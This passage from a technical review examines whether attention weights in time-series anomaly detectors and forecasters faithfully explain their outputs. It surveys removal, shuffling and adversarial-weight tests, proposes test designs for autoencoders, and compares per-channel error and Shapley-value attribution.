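In the real data, the network failed to reconstruct a spike on one Wednesday, which Pydi and Advaith attribute to a reduced weight. It did reconstruct a peak on a Tuesday, which they attribute to a daily pattern that the network had learned. These data have no labelled faults, so nobody can tell whether the spike or the peak was a fault.

### Interpretations chosen after seeing the map

These studies would be more convincing if their designers had predicted which way the weights would change. Before the reactor test, for example, Vasili and colleagues could have stated that a faulty sensor's time weight would fall by at least a tenth. A rise or no change would then have counted against the method.

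In both studies, the time weights might partly follow how high a reading is, whether or not it is abnormal. The weights fell when readings were unusually high and, in the building study, rose when a reading was unusually low. Vasili and colleagues also found that the higher a faulty reading was, the lower its weight became. The pool detector's normal weight at 175 seconds is evidence against this explanation, although other faults may have affected that weight. A reactor test with faults that lower the readings would help to show whether the weights follow the level of a reading or its abnormality.

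Pereira and Silveira interpreted attention maps in the same way in their early solar study. They plotted one map for each of six kinds of day: normal, briefly shaded, cloudy, snowy, with an inverter fault, and with a spike. The maps for some of the abnormal days showed links between distant hours. They took these links as a sign that the network was searching for long-term dependencies because those days were hard to reconstruct, and as support for detecting faults by reconstruction.

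The distant links could also come from their scoring rule, which favours similar hidden states. A day on which a snow-covered panel produces little for hours could have many such links, however easy that day is to rebuild. The colours can also exaggerate the links, because they run on a logarithmic scale from 0.001 to 1. Equal weights over the 96 time steps would each be about 0.01, a third of the way up the scale, so a distant link can be clearly visible while contributing only about one percent of the weighted sum. Pereira and Silveira are more cautious about using the maps to detect faults, which they leave to future work.

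Newer papers on other kinds of networks interpret attention weights similarly. *Asymmetric-Loss-Guided Hybrid CNN-BiLSTM-Attention Model for Industrial RUL Prediction with Interpretable Failure Heatmaps* (2026) describes a network that predicts how much longer an engine will run before it fails. In maps for five engines, the largest weights were always on the five to ten most recent of 30 time steps. The paper presents these maps to maintenance engineers as explanations of each prediction. But if every engine has nearly the same map, engineers can't use it to tell why one engine has less life left than another.

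*Generative Learning for Simulation of Vehicle Faults* (2024) studies a model that generates future sensor readings. Its analysis has the advantage of averaging the attention weights over many periods with and without faults. The engine sensors' average weight rose from 0.480 without a fault to 0.515 with one, while the transmission's fell from 0.520 to 0.485. The paper calls this logical because the engine is more complicated and has more parts that can fail. But the engine is just as complicated without a fault, so its complexity doesn't explain the change in weight. Because the two weights sum to one, there is only one difference, of 0.035, and the paper reports no measure of spread to compare it with.

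In the reactor, building and solar studies, nobody altered an attention weight to see whether the reconstructed signal or the anomaly score would change. Vasili and colleagues nevertheless write that their weights can be interpreted as sensitivity coefficients. A sensitivity coefficient measures how much an output changes when an input changes slightly, and they could have calculated it directly from the trained network. Altering weights also takes little extra work. *CVTA* (2026) tests a forecasting model this way by setting chosen attention weights to zero, rescaling the others and measuring the prediction error again.

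### Locating a fault without explaining the model

These maps may be useful to an operator even if they don't faithfully explain the network. If a sensor's time weight falls whenever that sensor fails, the operator knows which one to check, even if the weight had little effect on the reconstruction. The reactor study gives some support for this, since the faulty sensors had higher channel weights and lower time weights in all three altered recordings. An operator could learn to use both patterns, at least within that one trained network.

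This claim is about locating faults, and supporting it would require different evidence. The designers would have to fix a rule in advance, such as naming the sensor whose time weight has fallen furthest below its normal average. They would then apply it to many labelled faults, including real ones, and count the wrong answers. They would also need to retrain the network from several random starting points, because the direction of the change might differ between runs. They would have to compare the rule with the simplest alternative, naming the channel with the largest reconstruction error. Vasili and colleagues introduced attention because they considered that method unreliable, but they do not report how it performs on their faults.

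Locating a fault is different from explaining an alarm. In a false alarm, no sensor is faulty, but the engineer still has to find out which readings raised the anomaly score in order to correct the detector. An attention weight that merely tends to change when a sensor fails may not help with this.

Researchers who have tested localisation on labelled faults with self-attention autoencoders did not rely on the attention map. Shimillas, Malialis and colleagues (2025) found in *Transformer-based Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Localization* that errors can spread even between uncorrelated series.

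Shimillas and colleagues therefore hid one channel at a time, reran the network and recorded the change in total reconstruction error. A channel's score is this change plus part of the change for channels that correlate with it. On 19 measurements from application servers, the method identified the faulty channels at each time step with an F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.62 for the better of two earlier methods. On the SMD server recordings, the advantage was small, 0.70 against 0.68. An operator should expect lower scores, because these tests used the labels to decide how many channels the method should name.

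In *Low Rank Transformer for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection and Localization*, the same group instead multiplied the reconstruction errors by fixed coefficients for how strongly each input channel contributes to each reconstructed one. These coefficients don't use attention weights. To measure accuracy, the group selected as many channels as were actually faulty and counted how many of the faulty ones were among them. On SMD, the method found 56 percent of the faulty channels, compared with 44 percent for SARAD, which ranks channels by reconstruction error. On the SWaT water treatment data, it found 4 percent and SARAD found 3 percent. The two detectors also use different networks, so the differences in accuracy don't isolate the effect of the coefficients. Both methods did far worse on SWaT than on SMD, which is a reason for caution about results from three altered copies of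 a single reactor recording.

None of the attention studies asked operators whether the maps helped them. The closest comparison is *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, which uses SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to explain an autoencoder's error. The researchers applied it to 15,000 warranty claims at a car manufacturer and gave experts there the 114 most anomalous claims with a chart for each. Four experts said in interviews that the charts clearly showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with easy ones. The interviews are weak evidence that the explanations were useful, because they covered only four people and had no comparison group, and they don't show whether the explanations were faithful.

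*Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026) tests these qualities separately. The researchers first compared explanation maps for sound recordings with the segments that people had marked as abnormal. They then replaced the highlighted parts of a recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction and measured how far the error fell. Replacing parts that had nothing to do with the error should make little difference.

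One version of the second test replaces only segments that overlap with the human labels. If the network made an error because of a stretch of recording that people considered normal, this version wouldn't replace that stretch, so it couldn't show that the map had correctly identified the source of the error. Another version replaces every highlighted moment regardless of the labels, which makes it the better test of faithfulness. Designers could apply it to an attention map over time steps without changing the network. They would replace the readings with the largest weights and check whether the anomaly score falls further than it does when they replace randomly chosen readings.

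## Experiments that alter attention weights to test faithfulness

The designers in the case studies examined attention weights without changing them. If the weights explain the output, moving them to other inputs should change the output.

In 2019, researchers developed ways to test whether attention weights in text classifiers faithfully explain the models' output. A few researchers have since tested forecasting models in similar ways, but nobody appears to have published such tests on an autoencoder with attention.

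### Shuffled and adversarial weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, trained recurrent networks to classify texts, answer questions about them and judge whether one sentence follows from another. In each network, attention combines the hidden states of the words into one context vector, and a final layer computes the output from that vector.

The first test compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word while the weights stay fixed. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in the output. Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings, is the share of word pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders. The table gives the average τ for the two classes in each data set.

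| Task | Attention and gradient | Attention and leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 0.36, 0.34 | 0.33, 0.30 |
| Diabetes in hospital discharge summaries | 0.36, 0.31 | 0.29, 0.24 |
| Acute or chronic anaemia in discharge summaries | 0.48, 0.50 | 0.47, 0.49 |
| Baseball or hockey post | 0.18, 0.11 | 0.08, 0.16 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.36 means that the rankings agree on 68 percent of word pairs. Random rankings would agree on 50 percent.

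Next, Jain and Wallace shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. The network gave one negative film review a 1 percent probability of being positive, with a large weight on the word "waste". Shuffling changed this probability by a median of only 0.6 percentage points. The changes were equally small for many other texts, including some where one word had most of the weight.

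Jain and Wallace also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the original weights but change a classifier's output by at most 0.01. They measured this difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets that put their weight on entirely different words. For many texts, they found adversarial weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to this maximum. In the film review, the adversarial weights emphasised "was" instead of "waste". They argue that a heat map highlighting either word would therefore be misleading.

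Discharge summaries that the network classified as diabetic were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and adversarial weights were harder to find. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words, such as "diabetic", determine the classification, so the network has to attend to them. By analogy, attention might explain a detector's response to a sharp spike better than its response to a slow drift that affects the whole window.

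### Removing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed weights instead of rearranging them. To remove a set $R$ of hidden states whose weights add up to $m$, they set those weights to zero and rescaled the others so that they again sum to one:

$$\alpha'_i = 0 \ \text{ for } i \in R, \qquad \alpha'_i = \frac{\alpha_i}{1-m} \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Without the rescaling, the context vector would shrink towards zero in a way that the network never encountered in training.

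Removing the largest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a randomly chosen one. But in recurrent networks that apply attention to the sentences of a text, 84 to 90 percent of texts, depending on the data set, kept the same predicted category after either removal. This is surprising because most of the texts had ten or fewer sentences.

Serrano and Smith then removed attention weights from largest to smallest until the predicted category changed. If the ranking reflects importance, this should take few removals. They compared this order with a random one and with one based on the gradient of the network's confidence with respect to each weight. The attention order often needed fewer removals than the random order, but the gradient order usually needed even fewer. In every network with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient order needed fewer removals than the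 attention order outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1.

The number of removals needed to change the predicted category depended heavily on the encoder. It was highest with a recurrent encoder, lower with an encoder that combined each word only with its close neighbours, and lowest with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention also ranked the words about as well as the gradient or better. A recurrent encoder seems to spread the evidence over many hidden states, so removing a few of them has little effect. In an autoencoder, attention on the raw readings might therefore be more faithful than attention on recurrent states, but this has not been tested.

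### Weights that a network could learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted that attention weights correlate weakly with gradients but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes attention. A film review has 179 words on average, and the network reduces their hidden states to a single probability, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result. Finding another explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

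Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second network $a$ to imitate the outputs of the original network $b$ while using different weights. For each text, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two predictions are. The second term rewards differences between the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the reward. The same learned parameters must now produce the adversarial weights for every text.

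They also tested whether the attention weights would help a simpler network that processes each word without its context. They gave this network the weights from the recurrent networks and trained its other parameters. The table gives F1 scores, with $\lambda = 0.001$ for the adversarial network.

| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
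| Recurrent, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Recurrent, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Recurrent, adversarial weights | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple, weights from the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple, weights from the adversarial network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

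On film reviews, the adversarial network was as accurate as the original, although its attention weights diverged from the original weights by 0.615 on average, close to the maximum. So very different weights can lead to the same predictions even when a network has to compute the weights itself. But the adversarial network's outputs changed more than those Jain and Wallace obtained by choosing weights for each text, which suggests that their experiment exaggerated how freely attention can vary.

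The last two rows support the original weights. The simple network did better with them than with weights it learned itself, and it did worse with the adversarial weights than with equal weights on both sets of reviews. The adversarial network probably performed well with such weights because each recurrent state also contains information about neighbouring words. The simple network has no recurrent states, so it needs weights that emphasise the informative words.

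This shows that the original attention weights contain useful information about the words, but not that the recurrent network's output depended on those words, since the simple network is a different model. It is therefore a weaker test of faithfulness than altering the attention weights in the original network.

The results with equal weights show when attention is worth interpreting. On two news datasets not in the table, equal weights lowered F1 by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded these datasets from their later tests, saying that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". The same objection applies to MSCAD, the autoencoder in which a plain average gave about nine tenths of the benefit of attention.

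Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting points. The attention weights for short film-review sentences were similar across the networks, but those for patients without diabetes varied widely, so it is less surprising that an adversarial search finds different weights for those patients. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also reports that attention was unstable on the diabetes data, and that averaging a network's parameters during training made attention more stable. This instability doesn't prove that any one network's weights are unfaithful, because each network may work differently. But an engineer who retrains a detector could get a different heat map for the same fault.

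### Which conclusions survived

These experiments show that an attention heat map is not the only possible explanation of an output, at least for recurrent text classifiers. Large weights also don't reliably identify the inputs a network needs for its decision. But learned weights are not arbitrary, and how much they explain depends on the task and the encoder. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly describes Wiegreffe and Pinter as concluding that attention is not the one faithful interpretation, but that the experiments don't show that it explains nothing. Mohankumar and colleagues later changed how they trained text models, which made the models more sensitive to shuffled weights.

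*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that adversarial training produced different attention weights for classification, but not for question answering or for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Jain and Wallace had already noted that they had not tested networks that output a sequence.

An autoencoder outputs a whole window, which in MA-VAE contains 3,328 numbers. Changing its attention weights without changing any of these numbers may be harder than doing so while keeping one probability the same. But the anomaly score is a single number, and many different reconstructions can produce the same score. Attention might therefore pass an adversarial test that compares reconstructions but fail one that compares scores.

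### Better accuracy without a better explanation

The strongest evidence that attention can improve accuracy without giving faithful explanations, or the reverse, comes from hospital records. Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, trained recurrent networks on clinical notes averaging about 2,600 to 3,900 words per patient. They compared networks with attention, networks without it, and a logistic regression that used only which words appeared in the notes.

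They also replaced the learned attention weights with weights from the logistic regression, without retraining the network. A word's new weight depended on how strongly the regression associated it with either outcome. The table gives the area under the ROC curve.

| Prediction | Logistic regression | Recurrent, no attention | Recurrent, attention | Attention weights replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
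| Return to intensive care | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Death within a year | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Complications after knee surgery | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Complications after hip surgery | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 25 types of illness | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.81 |

Attention raised the area under the curve by 0.08 to 0.13, but only to about the level of logistic regression. The replacement weights often differed considerably from the learned ones, yet they preserved most of the gain on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, predicting 25 types of illness, they lost more than half of the gain, so the learned weights mattered there. The surgery results are less certain, because the test sets contained only 48 patients with complications after knee surgery and 75 after hip surgery.

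In the same recurrent networks, attention correlated only weakly with gradients, with an average τ between 0.24 and 0.49. Jain and colleagues could also shuffle the attention weights or replace them with adversarial ones without changing most predictions. Attention made these networks much more accurate but did not reliably explain their output.

They also tested networks with a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately. In these networks, τ rose to between 0.55 and 0.89, but changing the attention weights still left most predictions intact. Attention can therefore agree well with gradients and still fail this test of faithfulness.

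### When the standard of comparison is wrong

A weak correlation with gradients counts against attention only if the gradients identify the important inputs. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, tested this on artificial time series, each with 50 channels and 50 time steps. They added a constant to selected readings in one class and subtracted it in the other, so they knew which readings distinguished the classes.

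They then trained recurrent, convolutional and self-attention networks and measured the importance of each reading with ten methods. Some used gradients, and others removed or replaced readings. Even in networks with more than 95 percent accuracy, these methods often failed to find the informative readings. The methods tended to identify the right time steps but marked nearly all the channels there as important. For the LSTM, a type of recurrent network, no method was clearly better than a random ranking.

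A network may not need every informative reading, so Ismail and colleagues also masked the readings that each method ranked highest. They replaced these readings with new values from the process that had generated the background, which kept the altered series realistic. The methods whose top-ranked readings reduced accuracy fastest when masked often had the lowest precision and recall for the informative readings, so a steep fall in accuracy alone does not show that a method has found them.

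These results weaken any argument that attention must be wrong because it disagrees with gradients. In the text experiments, gradients agreed well with leave-one-out, so two different measures disagreed with attention. For sensor data, researchers would have to show that gradients are reliable before using them to judge attention.

Ismail and colleagues substantially improved importance maps by scoring time steps and channels separately. They first masked each whole time step, then masked individual channels only at the steps that mattered, and multiplied the two scores. The resulting maps would be a better standard of comparison for attention than ordinary gradient maps.

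### Removing the most and least important weights in a forecaster

*CVTA* applies Serrano and Smith's removal test to a model that forecasts hospital measurements taken at irregular intervals. The model has two attention components, one for the latest value of each variable and one for its recent trend.

In a test with 37 variables, removing the three largest attention weights from both components raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, from a normal level of about 0.002. Removing the three smallest lowered it by about 0.00001. The paper concludes that the weights are faithful.

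The first result shows that attention strongly affects the forecast. The second is much less informative, because removing tiny weights from a weighted sum can hardly change it. Let $c$ be the original context vector and $c'$ the vector after removing weights that add up to $m$ and rescaling the rest. If $\bar{v}_R$ is the weighted average of the removed values, then $c = m\bar{v}_R + (1-m)c'$, so

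$$c' - c = m\,(c' - \bar{v}_R)$$

If the removed weights add up to 0.001, the context vector moves by only a thousandth of the distance between the weighted averages of the removed and remaining values. This is true even if the weights rank the other variables badly. With 37 variables, the three smallest weights add up to at most about 8 percent of the total, and usually much less when a few variables dominate.

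Comparing the largest weights with the smallest makes almost any attention component look faithful, provided that the rest of the network uses it. Random removal would give a fairer baseline, since it shows how much losing any three variables worsens the forecast. A harder test is to remove the three variables with the largest gradients. If that changes the forecast more than removing the three with the largest attention weights, the attention ranking has left out at least one important variable. The paper reports neither control.

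The test also measures prediction error, whereas faithfulness concerns the forecast itself. Removing a variable could improve some forecasts and worsen others by the same amount, which would leave the average error unchanged. Measuring the average absolute change in the forecast would avoid this problem.

Rescaling may also exaggerate the effect of removing large weights. If the three largest weights add up to 0.9, removing them and rescaling the rest makes each remaining weight ten times as large. The resulting context vector may be unlike any in training, so part of the increase in error could come from giving later layers unfamiliar input.

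The model's design limits what its weights can explain. The queries depend only on which variable the model is forecasting. The keys depend on how long ago each variable was measured and whether enough measurements exist, but not on the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times therefore get the same attention weights for the same forecast, even if one is healthy and the other is critically ill.

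One patient in the paper had a last measured lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply, that was dangerously high at 16.96 millimoles per litre. The model forecast 21.33, and the next measurement was 22.42. The paper gives a medical reason for each of the eight largest weights, of which the top two were bicarbonate at 0.22 and lactate at 0.17. But the weights would have been the same if all the patient's values had been normal, so they can't explain why this forecast was so high.

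Most of the forecast also bypassed attention, because the model adds its corrections to the last measured value. That value supplied 16.96 of the 21.33, and the attention components added 4.37. Lactate therefore had far more influence than its weight of 0.17 suggests. An autoencoder has a similar direct route from each reading to the anomaly score.

### Attention compared with other explanations of forecasts

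In *NVExplain*, Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026) used attention as a baseline for a new explanation method that measures how a network's internal representation changes as the input window moves forward. They tested several methods on MOMENT, a pretrained forecasting model. Each method ranked the latest 128 time steps by importance for a forecast of the next 72 steps.

They replaced the highest-ranked steps with the channel's average. A forecast step passed if its value changed by more than a minimum amount and clearly more than it did when random or low-ranked steps were replaced. The table gives the percentage of forecast steps that passed. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, and TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for time series.

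| Data | Random | Attention | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Li and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Influenza-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

Attention did worse than random on two data sets and only slightly better on a third. On the weather data, it beat integrated gradients. In a second test, Li and colleagues gradually replaced either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked steps and compared the effects. On three of the four data sets, including the weather data, the steps with the smallest attention weights had the larger effect.

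This result is evidence against using raw attention to explain this forecaster, but not a full test of attention. Li and colleagues do not specify which layers and heads supplied the weights, and a map from one layer covers only part of a self-attention network's calculation. They changed the inputs, not the weights, so the results show only whether large weights correspond to influential time steps. Replacing readings with an average can also create unrealistic series. The results are preliminary and include no measure of variation between runs.

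Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, avoid part of this problem. Their model, SHAPformer, is trained to forecast from incomplete inputs. To leave out a group of inputs, it blocks attention to them, and the change in the forecast measures their contribution. Because the model was also trained with blocked inputs, the test doesn't create conditions that are unfamiliar to it.

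One test of SHAPformer's explanations used artificial electricity demand, for which each input's importance could be calculated from the formula that generated the data. SHAPformer came close to these values, although it underestimated the effect of the month. The test also included the Temporal Fusion Transformer, which calculates importance values in a dedicated layer that selects variables. Its values did not resemble the correct ones, and it assigned some importance to two inputs that were pure noise.

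The Temporal Fusion Transformer's forecasts were still about as accurate as SHAPformer's, with an error of 0.059 compared with 0.060. So built-in importance values can be misleading even when a model forecasts accurately. The comparison favours SHAPformer somewhat, because Hertel and colleagues used SHAP to calculate the correct importance values. These values also describe the process that generated the data, and the Temporal Fusion Transformer may have learned to use the inputs differently.

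### Whether any single score can be faithful

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that common methods cannot explain a forecaster's overall behaviour by giving each reading one importance score, because successive readings are related. The methods can fail to distinguish a reading that the model uses directly from one that only predicts another reading the model uses.

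Suppose the second reading equals the first plus random noise, $x_2 = x_1 + \varepsilon$. One model outputs $x_2$ as its forecast and ignores $x_1$, while another outputs $x_2 - 2x_1$. Given only $x_1$, the expected forecast is $x_1$ for the first model and $-x_1$ for the second. A score based on the size of this expected forecast is the same for both models, although only the second uses $x_1$ directly.

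The example is sound for scores based on one reading at a time, but the paper extends the argument too far. It claims that SHAP must also give $x_1$ some importance in the first model, yet KernelSHAP, a common version of SHAP, gives $x_1$ a score of zero in the paper's experiment. The four gradient methods in the experiment also distinguish the two models correctly.

The paper also requires two models that behave identically on realistic data to receive the same explanation. This requirement is questionable for fault detectors. Suppose that two sensor readings, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are always equal in normal operation. A detector with the score $(x_2 - x_1)^2$ and one that always outputs zero would then agree on all normal data. If the realistic data included no faults, both detectors would have to receive the same explanation, although only the first can detect a difference between the sensors.

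The paper discusses attention only briefly and does not test it. Its argument is about explanations of a model's general behaviour, whereas an engineer usually wants to know why a particular alarm went off. The argument gives a reason not to average attention maps into a general ranking of sensors, but it doesn't show whether the weights explain a single alarm.

### How to test an autoencoder

A text classifier has one output to monitor, but tests of an autoencoder need to measure the rebuilt signal and the anomaly score separately. Suppose that altered weights move the rebuilt signal from $\hat{x}$ to $\hat{x} + d$, and let $r = x - \hat{x}$ be the original residual. The squared-error score then changes by

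$$s' - s = \lVert d \rVert^2 - 2\,r \cdot d$$

If a reading is 5 and its rebuilt value moves from 2 to 8, the squared-error score stays at 9. A small change in the rebuilt value can also affect the score by very different amounts. Raising it from 5 to 5.1 increases the score by only 0.01, while raising it from 2 to 2.1 lowers the score by 0.59. A test that measured only the reconstruction or only the score could therefore miss a large effect on the other.

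The tests with gradients and leave-one-out need a further change, because each reading affects the score both directly and through the network. Experimenters can separate these two routes by writing the score as

$$s(u, x) = \lVert x - f(u) \rVert^2$$

where $f$ is the autoencoder, $u$ is the window that the encoder receives and $x$ is the window used for the comparison. Normally they are the same. Changing a reading only in $u$ isolates the effect that attention could explain, while changing it only in $x$ isolates the direct effect that attention cannot explain.

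Any replacement reading in $u$ should also be realistic. A zero or an average may look like a fault, especially if it breaks a relation with other sensors. The experimenter could instead use a value from a similar normal window or a prediction from the surrounding readings.

Removing attention weights in a text classifier should make it less confident in a category if those weights carried the evidence for it. In an autoencoder, however, almost any damage to attention can worsen the reconstruction and raise the anomaly score, so an alarm may persist even after the weights that helped to cause it are removed. Experimenters should therefore compare the change in anomaly score for a faulty window with the change for similar normal windows, since only the difference between the two provides information about the fault.

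The other tests need changes too:

| Test | Version for an autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Shuffled weights | Shuffle the weights in every head and for every output step, because each has its own set. |
| Removed weights | Remove the largest weights, random ones and those with the largest gradients, using the same number each time. |
| Equal weights | Train the detector again with equal weights and compare both accuracy and reconstruction over several seeds. |
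| Different seeds | Compare the attention maps of several trained detectors on the same faults. |
| Frozen weights | Give the weights to a simpler autoencoder that encodes each time step separately. |
| Trained adversary | Train a second autoencoder to match the rebuilt signal with different weights, then compare its scores on faults. |

The trained adversary needs testing on faults because autoencoders usually learn from normal data alone, and two networks that rebuild normal windows identically could still respond differently to a broken sensor. If the adversary also matched the original model's anomaly scores on many kinds of fault, the original attention map would not be the only possible explanation of the resulting alarms.

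Even with these changes, some results could be misleading. A VAE samples its latent variables at random, so its output may differ slightly from run to run. The runs with original and altered weights therefore need to use the same random samples, or the latent means instead. During steady operation, neighbouring hidden states may be almost identical, so shuffling their weights would have little effect. Windows in which the readings vary are a better test.

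In a network like Pereira and Silveira's, the decoder also receives information that bypasses attention, so experimenters should first test whether it uses attention at all. They can do this by replacing all the context vectors with their averages over normal data. If neither the reconstruction nor the score changes, the decoder isn't using attention and the attention weights explain nothing. In MA-VAE, by contrast, everything the decoder receives passes through attention.

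Artificial data could make these tests easier to interpret. The software *xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026) generates a background signal, adds a distinctive pattern such as a peak, and records the pattern's exact position. Baer designed it for classification, but an experimenter could train an autoencoder on backgrounds alone and use the added patterns as faults. Comparing the attention map with the recorded position would show whether the map located the fault, while altering the attention weights would show whether the network's output depended on them. Baer warns that tests based on changing inputs can depend heavily on how the inputs are changed, so it would be sensible to repeat such tests with several kinds of replacement.

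Vasili and colleagues' reactor model would be a practical one to test first because it has only six channel weights and 120 time weights per window. An experimenter could alter each weight in turn using the existing recordings.

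## Methods that trace an anomaly score to its inputs

Engineers can investigate an alarm without attention weights by listing the channels with the largest errors, dividing the anomaly score among the inputs, or looking for a change to the readings that would have prevented the alarm. Most of these methods work on any autoencoder, and several have outperformed attention maps in tests. But all of them can wrongly point to a healthy sensor, as an example with two sensors shows.

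### Per-channel reconstruction error

The squared-error score is a sum over channels, so the simplest explanation of an alarm is each channel's share of it. Holly, Heel and colleagues (2022), in *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems*, used this approach for a cooling system with 34 sensors. Their recurrent autoencoder receives ten one-minute readings from each sensor. When the total error exceeds the threshold, they rank the channels by their average squared error over the window:

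$$e_i = \frac{1}{w}\sum_{k=0}^{w-1} \big(x_{i,t+k} - \hat{x}_{i,t+k}\big)^2, \qquad w = 10$$

A table compiled by three maintenance experts then links each sensor to a component and a type of failure. One sensor accounted for 49 percent of the error in one anomaly, where the next-largest share was 12 percent, and 32 percent in another. Holly and colleagues value this consistency, but they did not check the sensor against a known cause. The results would also be consistent if the network reconstructed that sensor's readings poorly whenever anything went wrong.

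The ranking's main weakness, which Takeishi (2019) points out in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, is that errors spread between channels. Suppose two temperature sensors on the same pipe normally agree. An autoencoder compresses their readings into one number, $z = 0.8x_1 + 0.2x_2$, and rebuilds both readings as $z$, which is exact whenever the sensors agree. Then sensor 1 fails and reads 30 degrees while the pipe is at 20.

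| Sensor | Reading | Rebuilt reading | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (faulty) | 30 | 28 | 4 |
| 2 (healthy) | 20 | 28 | 64 |

The healthy sensor accounts for 94 percent of the score, so the ranking would send a technician to the wrong one.

For this network, the score simplifies to

$$s = 0.68\,(x_1 - x_2)^2$$

The score depends only on the gap between the sensors, so it would also be 68 if the pipe were at 30 degrees and sensor 2 were reading too low. To find the faulty sensor, a method therefore needs other information, such as the usual temperature or a third sensor's reading.

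TeVAE's attribution, which ranks channels by their probability instead of their squared error, has the same weakness.

### Dividing the score with Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the players. Here the gain is the anomaly score and the players are the $d$ inputs. The Shapley value of input $i$ is the average amount by which the score changes when that input becomes known, over every order in which the inputs could become known:

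$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-1-|S|)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$D$ is the set of all inputs, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the inputs in $S$ are known. Defining $v(S)$ is difficult because an autoencoder needs a value for every input.

One option is to fill in the unknown inputs with reference values, but the result then depends on which temperature the engineer considers normal. With a reference of 20 degrees for both sensors, sensor 1 adds 68 to the score whether or not sensor 2 is known, and sensor 2 adds nothing, so the whole score is assigned to sensor 1, the faulty one. With a reference of 30 degrees, the whole score is assigned to the healthy sensor, and with 25 degrees each sensor is assigned 34.

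Takeishi avoids fixed references by averaging over the values that the unknown inputs are likely to have, given the known ones. This average can be calculated exactly for PCA, the linear method described earlier. When only one temperature sensor is known, the other is likely to agree with it, so the expected score is low whichever sensor is known. The two sensors would therefore receive about equal shares of the score, which is reasonable when the only evidence is that they disagree.

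Takeishi tested this method on the specifications of cars and trucks, such as price, engine size and weight, which are not time series. Takeishi trained the model on 300 vehicles. Each of the 957 trials took one of 87 other vehicles and replaced one of its 11 features with the highest value in the test set.

| Ranking method | Altered feature ranked first | Altered feature in the top three |
|---|---|---|
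| Raw error | 31.6% | 60.5% |
| Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% |

Shapley values were clearly better, but in more than half of the trials they still failed to rank the altered feature first. Some of these failures may have been unavoidable, because replacing a value that is already near the maximum changes little. On ten other data sets, the median correlation between raw errors and Shapley values ranged from 0.76 to 0.98, so the two methods often produce similar explanations.

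*Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP* uses Shapley values differently. The method first selects the features with the largest errors, then uses SHAP to estimate how much the other inputs contributed to each feature's rebuilt value. In the example, it would select sensor 2 and show the operator that its rebuilt value of 28 came mainly from sensor 1.

The researchers also tried SHAP on the total error. The features it ranked highest were mostly those with the largest raw errors, so SHAP added little.

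A test of whether the explanations were correct used autoencoders built by hand around known relations such as $x_5 = x_1 + x_2$, with a relation broken in 5,000 records. The explanations contained the right features in all but seven cases, and in every case once SHAP had more reference records. The right features were all those in the broken relation ($x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_5$ in this example), so the test shows that the method finds the broken relation, but not that it identifies the feature that broke it.

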